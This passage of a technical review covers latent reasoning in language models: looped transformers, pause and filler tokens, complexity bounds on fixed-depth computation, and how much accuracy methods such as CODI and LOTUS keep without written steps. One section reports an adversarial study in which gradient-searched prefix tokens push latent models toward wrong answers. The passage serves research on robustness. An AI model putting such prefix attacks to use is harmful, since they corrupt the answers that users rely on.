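Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments are more informative about looping itself. Small models trained on invented biographies stored about two bits of information per weight, with or without loops. Looping did help models evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps, a task that requires combining facts. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a model with three layers looped four times got 92.2% right, while one with three layers run once got 11.0%. An ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8%, despite having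 four times as many weights in its layers. Because it was as deep as the looped model, it probably had enough layers to carry out the procedure but didn't learn it well within the training budget.

### Where the returns stop

Most of the open models that followed use few loops. The table shows how accuracy changes with the number of loops, in percent:

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
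| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Dory1.0-4B before fine-tuning, MMLU | 68.2 | 70.8 | – | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| LoopCoder-v2, SWE-bench Verified | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 | – |

Ouro's rise from 41% to 67% overstates the benefit of looping, because a network trained to run four times does badly when it stops after one. Dory, an NVIDIA model that did most of its training with a single loop, gained three points from looping. Dory never trained with more than four loops, and Ouro used four in all but the first stage of its training. With eight loops, Ouro got worse and Dory stayed the same.

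*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate 7-billion-weight coding model for each number of loops. Two loops were much better than one at fixing real software bugs, but three were worse than no looping at all. Part of this decline comes from running the loops in parallel to save time, which requires giving each token the previous token's state from the loop before instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit of looping shrinks after the second. The decline at three loops therefore doesn't show that a third loop would hurt an ordinary looped model.

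*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) also uses two passes, through a stack of 22 layers. It reports that this kept about 75% of a standard transformer's token efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token of training text. More passes added little accuracy, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes one likely reason for the diminishing returns. In looped models, the hidden states of most tokens eventually settle at a fixed point, after which another pass changes almost nothing. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), which varied which parts of the network repeat, also found that each additional loop helped less. The limit may depend partly on the training method, since the small models in *LoopMTP* (2026) kept getting better at predicting text as loops were added to the design.

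Looping doesn't save computation in training either. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary one that has 2.7 times as many weights and needs the same computation to run. With the same training data, the looped model scored within about a point of the larger one on mathematics and reading comprehension, but the larger model held more knowledge and took less computation to train. Looping makes most sense when memory is the main constraint, as on a phone or laptop.

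### Fewer written tokens

Dory gives the most direct evidence that loops can replace some written text. Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dory1.0-4B*, tested the finished model on 12 benchmarks, where its average score was 35.2 with one loop, 39.7 with two and 40.6 with four. They also counted the tokens it wrote, including its reasoning, on four sets of tasks where it works as an agent:

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt, 1 loop | 4 loops | Turns per attempt, 1 loop | 4 loops |
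|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 212,000 | 85,000 | 116 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks) | 109,000 | 54,000 | 134 | 82 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 33,600 | 24,800 | 88 | 73 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 23,000 | 17,600 | 21.3 | 19.8 |

On office work, the model wrote 60% less, almost entirely because it finished in fewer turns. It wrote only 5% less per turn. It may have made better decisions, and so avoided mistakes and repeated attempts, rather than moved its reasoning inside the network. The banking results fit the idea of internal reasoning better, since each turn was 18% shorter and the number of turns hardly changed.

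None of these models eliminated the need for written reasoning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the two-loop version of LoopCoder-v2 to write out its reasoning, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 35.4% to 62.3%. Adding the second loop without written reasoning had raised the score by only eight points. Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of Ouro to write long solutions and used them for their hardest mathematics tests.

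After reports that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, Raschka pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. A model that does more computation in each forward pass may need to write less, but the same is true of a model with more layers.

### Pause tokens and filler tokens

Extra positions are a simpler way to add computation. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal and colleagues (2023) put copies of a pause token after the question and ignored the model's output until it had processed the last one. A model with a billion weights improved on eight of nine tasks when it had pause tokens throughout its training. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, but only one point on GSM8K. Adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

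All the pause tokens pass through the layers together, and at each layer a position can use only what other positions have computed in the layers below. For 12 × 34, the model could compute 48 at one pause token and 360 at another, but it can't add them until a later layer. A 12-layer model therefore has only 12 layers in which to do steps in order, however many pause tokens it is given. When the model produces a written token or a latent thought, it feeds that back into the first layer and can use another 12 layers. This may be why latent thoughts helped much more than pause tokens on GSM8K in the Coconut experiments.

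*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tests a small transformer on a problem that suits parallel work. Given a list of items made up of digits, the model must decide whether any three sum to zero modulo 10. A list of 12 has 220 possible trios, and the model can check each one independently. It solved these problems perfectly when a row of dots came before the answer, but scored 66% when it answered immediately.

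The model learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions whose steps could be done in parallel. Solutions in which each step depended on the last did not teach it to use them. A lack of such training may be why dots made no difference in Wei and colleagues' prompting experiment.

Some recent models can use filler without being trained to. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when filler, such as a list of counting numbers, came before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

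### What fills the extra capacity

Loops and blank positions let a model do more hidden reasoning, but how it uses them depends on training. *Closing the Loop* reports that running the layers of Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly did not improve its answers until the model had further training and a small change that mixed the original text back in at each loop. Saunshi and colleagues' addition models learned from answers alone, but Pfau and colleagues' model needed worked solutions.

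The developers of a looped model may not know what each pass through its layers does. Nanbeige's team did not assign a role to either pass. From the signals they monitored in training, the team thinks the first pass mostly builds a high-level representation of the text, rather than a rough solution for the second to refine. Their next model, Nanbeige4.5, repeats only some of its layers.

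## What can be computed without writing steps down?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. This is enough for problems that split into parts the network can handle at the same time, but it may not be enough when each step depends on the previous one and longer inputs need more steps. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires, makes this distinction precise.

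Most theorems about transformers show only that some setting of the weights solves the problem. Training may still fail to find those weights, and a model that learns a task on short inputs may fail on longer ones. Theorists know much less about training, and very little about generalization.

### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Theorists compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which have to operate one after another. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it without getting deeper as the input gets longer, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of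 the input length n, such as n³.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. The usual assumption is that the network stores each number with limited precision, about log n bits. Each layer then corresponds to a small, fixed number of levels of gates, so a fixed number of layers makes a circuit of fixed depth.

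TC0 includes some problems that look sequential. One is parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. A person might read eight bits from left to right and keep switching between "even" and "odd". A circuit can instead compute T_j for every j at once, where T_j is 1 if at least j of the bits are 1, and then add with alternating signs:

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + T₅ − T₆ + T₇ − T₈

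With three ones, the alternating sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of ones is odd. The encyclopedia entry *TC (complexity)* lists parity and majority as problems inside TC0 that fixed-depth circuits without majority gates cannot solve. Multiplying two n-digit numbers is also in TC0, so the limits of TC0 don't explain why GPT-2 Small failed to internalize eleven-digit multiplication. Either the network was too small or training didn't find the solution.

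A harder problem is to find where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of n moves, each of which rearranges them. This problem is complete for NC1, a class of circuits whose depth grows in proportion to log n. "Complete" means that a fixed-depth solution to this problem would give one for every problem in NC1. Most theorists think no such solution exists, but this is a conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from OpenAI's October release, has 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates TC0 from NC1.

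Proofs that a task requires a minimum amount of computation are becoming less rare. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's November proof of such a minimum for multiplying matrices. Aaronson had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### What written steps and blank positions add

A model that writes down its steps can record the arrangement of the cups after each move and read it back before the next. Each token therefore needs only a small update, and n tokens are enough for n moves.

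The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that about log n steps add little, because the model stays within L, the problems a computer can solve with very little memory. About n steps let it recognize every regular language. These are the problems, such as the cups problem, that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input. If the number of steps can be any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in time that is also a fixed power of n. According to Zhu and colleagues in *Reasoning by Superposition*, Feng and colleagues showed that written steps let a constant-depth transformer solve certain P-complete problems, the hardest in P.

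Does the extra power ever run out? Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that it doesn't. Let CoT(r) be the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with on the order of r written steps. For any reasonable r that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^{1+ε})

where ⊊ means that everything on the left is also on the right, but not the reverse. Some problems are solvable with n^{1.01} steps but not with any constant multiple of n.

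The proof uses a 1965 theorem that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. A transformer can simulate t computer operations in about t written steps, and a computer can simulate t written steps in roughly t² operations, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Combined with the theorem, these simulations show that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. To prove the same for a smaller increase in steps, Le and colleagues add meaningless symbols to the input. If transformers could solve the same problems with n steps as with n^{1+ε}, this padding would extend the equality to n^{1+2ε}, then n^{1+3ε}, and eventually contradict the result for t⁹.

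Huang and colleagues cite later work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that padding a transformer with blank positions lets it compute more, because each blank can hold an intermediate result. But blanks, like pause tokens, add no depth. A fixed-depth model with n³ blanks is still a fixed-depth circuit with a polynomial number of gates, so it stays inside TC0.

### Why latent computation can take fewer rounds

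*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, by Kevin Xu and Issei Sato, represents a problem as a graph in which each node combines the results of earlier nodes. A model that writes out its steps evaluates one node per token, so the number of tokens it needs grows with the size of the graph. Coconut or a looped transformer can evaluate all the nodes on one level together, so the number of iterations grows only with the graph's depth. Finding the parity of eight bits by combining them in pairs takes seven nodes on three levels, and therefore seven written steps or three iterations.

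To achieve this saving, the latent model in Xu and Sato's construction needs more weights as the graph gets larger, while the model that writes its steps down does not. The theory also allows a different network for each input length. Each loop recomputes the whole sequence, but Xu and Sato argue that the delay is similar because ordinary text generation spends much of its time waiting for memory.

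The result uses classes called TC^k, which are like TC0 except that the depth may grow as the k-th power of log n. With about (log n)^k iterations, latent models solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while models that write out the same number of steps stay within TC^{k−1}. For k = 1, about log n iterations are enough to track the cups, but log n written tokens leave the model inside TC0. The conclusion that latent models are strictly stronger here assumes that each class is larger than the one before, which has not been proved.

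Xu and Sato then trained small models on four problems that suit parallel work. The scores are in percent correct:

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a path exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
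| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The first row fits the theory well, since merging 64 rearrangements in pairs takes log₂ 64 = 6 rounds. The models with fewer written steps learned either from an evenly spaced selection of the full steps or by gradual deletion, and the table gives the better result of the two methods. Loops needed fewer rounds, but accuracy on paths and edit distance was slightly higher with 64 written steps than with eight loops.

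The experiments used only looped transformers to represent latent methods, because Xu and Sato found Coconut harder to train. In their theory, looped transformers and Coconut have equal power.

### What sampling adds

A model that writes out its steps usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and it can use this randomness to estimate quantities that take too long to compute exactly. One example is counting how many settings of true-or-false variables satisfy at least one of a long list of conditions, such as "A and not B, or C and D". Instead of checking every setting, the model can write out random ones, test them and estimate the total from the share that work. Coconut cannot do this because its latent thoughts are the same every time for a given input.

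Xu and Sato prove that a model that samples written steps can approximate some counts, and sample from some distributions, that a model using latent thoughts cannot in any number of iterations polynomial in n. In their graph-coloring experiment, the model that wrote its steps produced the valid colorings in nearly equal proportions, while the looped model repeatedly produced a smaller group of them.

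The proof assumes that some counting problems have fast randomized approximations but no fast deterministic ones. This assumption is doubtful, because many theorists expect every fast randomized algorithm, including these approximations, to have a reasonably fast deterministic counterpart. OpenAI's October results include a proof of the corresponding statement for algorithms with very little memory. The limitation also applies only to deterministic latent thoughts, and some methods, such as Latent Thought Flow, draw their thoughts at random.

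### Several search branches in one vector

Latent reasoning can also work in parallel within a single vector. In the superposition proof by Zhu and colleagues, each latent thought is a mixture of every point reached so far, and attention adds the points one connection away. A feed-forward layer then removes any point whose weight is below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal, which keeps noise from building up from one thought to the next.

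One set of weights works for every graph up to a fixed size, but the proof requires each point to have its own token and all token vectors to be at right angles to each other. A larger vocabulary therefore needs vectors with more dimensions. The prompt must also list every connection in a set format, stay within a maximum length, and end with two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable.

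The number of thoughts has to match the longest distance in the graph, which is a weakness when the graph is a long line. A line of 1,000 points could take 999 thoughts. According to Zhu and colleagues, a transformer whose depth grows with log n can solve the same problem. It could double the distance it covers in each round, so about ten rounds would be enough.

Training can find this solution, at least roughly. On questions that took three or four steps, Zhu and colleagues' two-layer latent model answered nearly all correctly, compared with 83% for the 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. Two-layer models that either wrote out their steps or answered immediately got about 75%, where guessing gives 50%. At the first latent thought, connections from reachable points received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the others. By the fourth, the scores were 0.29 and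 0.12, so the model separated the two groups much less clearly than the search in the proof does.

*Emergence of Superposition* explains mathematically why a trained model still keeps several branches. It tracks a quantity μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to connections that start at points it already contains. If μ is close to zero, the model attends to all connections equally and cannot search. If μ is very large, the model strongly favors points with many incoming connections and may drop the correct path. Under Coconut's training, μ rises and then stays bounded, so the model gives comparable weight to several plausible branches.

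That result covers a simplified network in which the first layer already copies the ends of each connection into place and only the second layer learns. Neither paper shows that a model trained on short paths would find much longer ones.

### Teaching parity one level at a time

Huang and colleagues address the training question for stepwise internalization. Their task is a version of parity in which the model must multiply k of the n inputs, each 1 or −1, and also has to discover which k to use.

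Training on answers alone gives the model almost no information about which inputs to multiply. If it has found seven of the eight hidden inputs, their product still matches the right answer only half the time, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a random one. Huang and colleagues cite a theorem that gradient-based methods of this kind cannot do meaningfully better than chance when the number of examples and updates is limited to a fixed power of n.

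Written steps solve this by giving feedback on each small product. With k = 8, suppose the hidden inputs are 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1. Huang and colleagues' level-by-level schedule, called Log-ICoT, puts blanks in place of the products it removes:

| Stage | Products of pairs | Products of fours | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | four blanks | −1, −1 | 1 |
| 3 | four blanks | two blanks | 1 |

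In stage 1, the first layer learns to compute the products of pairs. In stage 2, those products no longer appear in the text, so the second layer has to use the values the first layer now stores at the blank positions. In stage 3, the third layer combines the last two products. Unlike the original deletion method, Log-ICoT keeps a position for every step, so the text doesn't get shorter.

Each layer multiplies two numbers, each 1 or −1, by averaging them and applying a fixed function. Equal numbers average to 1 or −1, which the function turns into 1, and different numbers average to 0, which it turns into −1. Each layer only has to learn which two positions to attend to.

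The theorem covers a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is a power of 2 and grows in proportion to n. Each training stage needs a single weight update and, up to a constant factor, slightly more than n² examples. With high probability, the trained model gives the answer in one forward pass, with an error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

This guarantee depends on a network built around the task. Training changes only the attention weights. Huang and colleagues decide in advance which layer updates which positions, prevent each step from attending to anything at its own level or above, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after every update. The model receives the shape of the tree but not which inputs are hidden. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reasoning would be hard to divide into stages in this way.

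One experiment tested the method on a four-layer model with 16 hidden inputs out of 30, which can be chosen in about 145 million ways. The loss jumped after each deletion and then fell back to nearly zero, and attention in each layer settled on the correct two positions. The final model got all 2,000 new examples right after seeing at most a million in training, less than 0.1% of the possible inputs, so it had learned the rule rather than memorized the answers. But the new examples had the same hidden inputs and length as the training examples. In this design, doubling the number of hidden inputs would require another layer.

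Parity is in TC0, so circuits of a fixed depth can compute it at any length. The model needs more layers only because of the solution it learns from this training method.

### Which chains cannot fit?

The length of a written chain is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can internalize it. Parity and multiplication have long written solutions, but they can also be solved in parallel at a fixed depth. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as is probably the case, no fixed-depth model can track the cups for lists of every length. But any two consecutive moves combine into a single rearrangement, so a network can merge the moves in pairs, and twenty rounds of merging would cover a million moves. A model with dozens of layers could therefore have enough depth for any list it is likely to be given, though it would also need to be wide enough and to learn the method in training.

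Chains of steps are least likely to fit within a model's layers if the steps cannot be merged. When a computer runs a program, each instruction may depend on everything the earlier ones did, and finding the state halfway through usually requires running the first half. P-complete problems capture this difficulty, and most theorists believe that no parallel method can solve them in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n. If so, looping the layers log n times would not be enough, and a model with a fixed number of layers would fail on sufficiently long inputs.

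Le and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't rest on any conjecture. Some problems can be solved with n^{1.01} written steps but not with any constant multiple of n, so no single transformer can answer them directly at every length. The theorem also limits partial internalization. Training might cut a chain to a half or a tenth of its length, but for these problems it can't reduce n^{1.01} steps to a constant multiple of n. The proof doesn't identify a familiar task with this property, or the input length at which a model with, for example, 96 layers would begin to fail.

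## How much accuracy survives without the steps?

In models with up to 8 billion weights, the best methods of 2026 keep nearly all the accuracy that written steps provide on grade-school word problems. The evidence from competition mathematics is weaker, because latent reasoning has clearly beaten explicit CoT there only when the explicit model was weak. Models that skip the steps also fail more often on unusual inputs, which ordinary test scores don't measure.

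### The share of the gap recovered

Raw scores are hard to compare across models, because a stronger model does better with or without the steps. A more useful figure is the share of the gap between direct answers and written reasoning that a method recovers:

share recovered = (implicit − no-CoT) / (explicit − no-CoT)

All three terms are accuracies on the same test. A share of 0 means that the method did no better than training on answers alone, and a share of 1 means that the model lost nothing by not writing the steps. For stepwise internalization on GSM8K, the scores that Deng and colleagues published give these shares:

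| Model | Calculation, in percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | (30 − 13) / (41 − 13) | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | (35 − 17) / (44 − 17) | 0.67 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | (31 − 28) / (74 − 28) | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | (51 − 38) / (68 − 38) | 0.43 |

On nine-digit multiplication, the same method recovered 0.99 of the gap with GPT-2 Small, so the share depends heavily on the task.

A model with a higher share isn't necessarily more accurate. Mistral's share is lower than GPT-2 Medium's, but it solved 51% of the problems, while GPT-2 Medium solved 35%. GPT-4 solved 44% when Deng and colleagues prompted it to answer directly. The share also becomes meaningless when written steps hardly help. On ProsQA, explicit CoT scored less than a point higher than no-CoT, so Coconut's share would be about 25.

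The most common problem is a weak explicit baseline. On GSM8K, fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B that write their steps range from 49.5% in *Latent-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with latent thoughts, to 61.6% in the CODI experiments. CODI's score of 55.6% gives a share of 0.80 against the higher baseline and 1.33 against the lower one. Shares are therefore most informative when compared within a single paper, where all the models had similar training.

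### Word problems in larger models

Many latent methods fall further behind written-out reasoning in accuracy as models grow. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) measures this on three sizes of model and proposes a method, LOTUS, to prevent it. LOTUS adds 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole network over them six times. Each block corresponds to one written step. During training, the model has to predict the tokens of each step from its block's final hidden states, all in parallel, and then predict the answer. After training, it goes straight from the blank positions to the answer.

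This is the share of the GSM8K gap that each method recovered. SIM-CoT extends CODI by training a second network to reconstruct each written step from a latent thought.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| LOTUS | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With the largest model, LOTUS scored 70.0%, compared with 71.5% for explicit CoT and 38.3% for no-CoT. The explicit CoT baseline looks sound, since it was trained on the same 385,000 problems as LOTUS and came close to the 74.9% that Solgi and colleagues got from the same base model. LOTUS took 133 milliseconds for its hidden reasoning, while explicit CoT took 339 to write the steps as equations. When the training solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and explicit CoT took 964, and both scored about 68%.

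Other results are similar. *Sep-Latent* (2026) reports 56.8% accuracy for its latent method on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 56.2% for explicit CoT. LoRi, the distillation method of Solgi and colleagues, recovered 107% of the gap when applied to an 8-billion-weight model.

The shares are lower on GSM8K-Hard, where the numbers are larger. LoRi's share at 8 billion weights falls from 1.07 to 0.67, and LOTUS's at 3 billion falls from 0.95 to 0.87. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder but don't change the plan for solving the problem, so much of the remaining loss probably comes from errors in exact calculation.

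Some latent methods do worse than skipping the reasoning. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Qwen3-4B over four sets of word problems. Accuracy averages 79.2% with explicit CoT and 54.7% with no CoT. CoLaR, which merges several tokens into each latent thought, averages 50.7%, and Coconut averages 31.6%. Their shares are −0.16 and −0.95. Xie and colleagues took Coconut's scores from another paper, so differences in training may explain part of its deficit.

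### Too little depth or poor training?

A model that skips the steps may fail because it can't do enough computation or because training didn't find the right weights. Two experiments by Fan and colleagues on the 3-billion-weight model help distinguish these causes.

A looped network trained on answers alone, without the loss on the written steps, scored 63.3% on GSM8K, 25 points above the ordinary no-CoT model. Adding the steps to the training raised the score by only another 6.7 points, so most of the recovered accuracy came from extra computation rather than supervision on the steps. However, the base model had probably seen many worked solutions before these experiments, so it may have needed less supervision than a model trained from scratch.

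The other experiment varied the number of loops, either throughout training or only when using a model that had trained with six. The scores are in percent:

| Loops | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with this many | 14.6 | 23.2 | 52.6 | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| Trained with six, then stopped early | 40.0 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

With suitable weights, two loops are enough for 40% accuracy. A model trained with two loops scored only 14.6%, less than a model with no loops, so its low score is mostly a failure of training. The difference between 40% and 70% is a better estimate of the effect of having less depth, although it also reflects that the network was not trained to stop early.

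Models of Phi-3's size can probably recover more than the 0.07 of the gap that Phi-3 did. LOTUS and LoRi recovered 0.95 and 0.85 of the gap with a slightly smaller model, although both gave it more computation than stepwise internalization does.

### Problems harder than GSM8K

Few researchers have tested latent reasoning on much harder problems, partly because the training data is harder to use. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that solutions in the MATH benchmark are free-form text with no markers between steps. This rules out methods such as Coconut and SIM-CoT, which need to match latent thoughts to particular steps. The paper's own method scored about two points higher than CODI on MATH with models of 3 and 4 billion weights, and its output was about 87% shorter than explicit CoT.

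*Latent-GRPO* has the most favorable results for latent reasoning in models with 7 billion weights. Each latent thought is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of likely next tokens. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to reason in these mixtures, and reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. Averaging two correct lines of reasoning can produce a vector that doesn't lead to a correct answer, so when several attempts at a problem succeed, the method uses only one of them to change the first thought.

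The researchers trained an explicit and a latent version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. The scores are in percent, and the last row gives the average length of the reasoning in tokens or latent thoughts:

| Benchmark | Explicit, fine-tuned | Explicit, after reinforcement learning | Latent, fine-tuned | Latent, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 80.4 |
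| AIME 2024 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 6.7 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 | 36.7 |
| Average length | 4,798 | 5,466 | 1,309 | 1,649 |

The latent model was three points behind on average after fine-tuning and four points ahead after reinforcement learning. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the latent model's ten-point lead there amounts to three problems.

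The explicit baseline was weak. Both versions started from a model without long reasoning training and learned from worked solutions of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers chose this starting point because the full training data of existing reasoning models isn't public, so they couldn't have trained an equally good latent version of one. The shared starting point makes the comparison fair, but the result doesn't show that latent reasoning can match a strong reasoning model. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) tested a reasoning model of about the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with written reasoning. It scored 81.3% on MATH500, 41.9% on AIME 2024 and 31.0% on AIME 2025, all higher than the latent model. Xie and colleagues later improved the latent model by letting it choose how much to compress. It then scored 82.3% on MATH500, but only 26.9% on AIME 2024 and 25.8%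 on AIME 2025.

Soft Thinking, a technique in which a model reasons in mixtures without being trained to, lowered the same strong model's average over six benchmarks from 51.1% to 45.7%. Adding random noise to the mixtures brought the average back to 51.0%. The hybrid agents of Zou and colleagues were trained to reason this way, but they still wrote part of their reasoning, and their small lead over text-only agents on mathematics was within the margin of error.

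### What the models lose on unfamiliar inputs

Simple machines make it easier to see what a model has learned, because the correct rule is known exactly. Tsilivis and colleagues studied semiautomata, machines that hold a state and update it with each input. Most of their experiments used counters, which follow the rule

q_{t+1} = (q_t + σ_{t+1}) mod n

where q_t is the state after t inputs and σ_{t+1} is the next input. With n = 3, a counter in state 2 that receives another 2 moves to state 1. The model reads up to 25 inputs and must give the final state. The written steps are the states in between, which the researchers deleted from the left during training.

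The researchers trained each four-layer model 30 times with different random seeds and counted a run as successful if it got more than 95% of test problems right. Training on answers alone failed, while training with written steps succeeded and produced models that did almost as well when the distribution of inputs changed. Internalization often succeeded on familiar inputs, but nearly all runs either solved the task or stayed near chance.

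Even the successful runs often had poor accuracy on the changed inputs. On the counters for n = 3 and n = 4, accuracy on these inputs fell further as training removed more of the steps. The training inputs were uniformly random, whereas the changed ones had unusually large or small totals. For n = 3, the total of 25 random inputs is usually near 25 and seldom outside the range from 13 to 37. A model could learn the right remainder for totals in that range without learning a rule that works for others. A model that writes every state avoids this problem because it only adds two small numbers at a time. Extra layers improved accuracy on the changed inputs for n = 2 but not for n = 3 or n = 5, which suggests that lack of depth was not the main cause.

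Counters were harder to internalize when n was prime. Models had more trouble with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16, and making the feed-forward layers wider helped less for the primes. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because some counters split into smaller ones. The remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 together determine the remainder modulo 12, so a network can keep two small counters instead of a large one. They prove that a width proportional to the sum of these factors is enough, and the sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for n = 12 but 11 for n = 11. They conjecture that a counter with a more compact solution is easier to learn. This can't fully explain the results, because 16 was easier than 11 even though it is a power of a single prime and doesn't split.

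Training on a mixture of chain lengths, with a hint about how long the response should be, produced a model that could either answer directly or write out every state. It did better on the changed inputs when it wrote out the states. Models that had gone through gradual deletion didn't regain this ability.

### Misleading the model on purpose

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested how easily small changes to a question can mislead a model. They covered eight latent models, five for text and three for images, on six benchmarks. For the text models, they put three or five extra tokens before a math problem and used the model's own gradients to find the tokens most likely to produce a chosen wrong answer. The correct answer stayed the same. These are the results on 300 or fewer GSM8K problems, in percent correct:

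| Model | Reasoning | Original problem | With five extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | written | 77.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | written | 40.7 | 25.3 |
| CODI | latent | 56.0 | 3.9 |
| PCCoT | latent | 48.3 | 1.1 |
| SIM-CoT | latent | 42.7 | 0.9 |
| CoLaR | latent | 27.3 | 0.2 |
| RoT | latent | 24.3 | 4.2 |

Numbers reduced accuracy the most. They appeared in 70% of the successful prefixes against CODI but in fewer than 1% of those against Llama. When Chen and colleagues limited the prefixes to tokens without numbers, CODI still got 26% of the problems right. In a second test, which needed no access to the model's weights, they put irrelevant sentences containing numbers before each problem. The latent models again lost more accuracy than the explicit ones.

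To test whether the latent thoughts caused the drop in accuracy on altered problems, the researchers swapped the thoughts from the original and altered versions. CODI's accuracy on original problems fell from 56% to 33% when it received thoughts from the altered versions. Its accuracy on altered problems rose from 3% to 26% when it received the original thoughts. Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its reasoning, recovered completely when given its original reasoning, scoring 70% on altered problems. CODI's thoughts therefore explain only part of its drop in accuracy. RoT's thoughts had almost no effect on its answers to the original problems.

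The image models were vulnerable too. Changing each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255 reduced the accuracy of LVR, a latent model, from 72% to 0.3% on a visual search test. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an explicit model, fell from 42% to 9%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of latent reasoning. The models that wrote out their steps were general-purpose, while methods such as CODI usually train on a narrow set of word problems in which nearly every number matters. A model with that training might be misled by irrelevant numbers even if it wrote out its steps. The search for harmful tokens may also work better on a model that answers after a few latent thoughts than on one that first writes a long passage. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on the same word problems to write out its steps.

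### Removing only some of the steps

Developers can keep some of the written reasoning. In stepwise internalization, they can stop deleting steps early, as Deng and colleagues did for eleven-digit multiplication. Accuracy depends on which parts they remove as well as how much.

Xie and colleagues trained a small network to compress a few tokens of reasoning into one vector. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K-Hard fell from 54.7% to 17.3% when they compressed random stretches of two to five tokens, but only to 51.8% when they left all the numbers as text and compressed only the words around them. The amount of compression explains some of this difference, because keeping the numbers left the reasoning at about 80% of its original length, compared with about 30% for random compression. Still, the result is consistent with other latent methods losing more accuracy on problems with large numbers.

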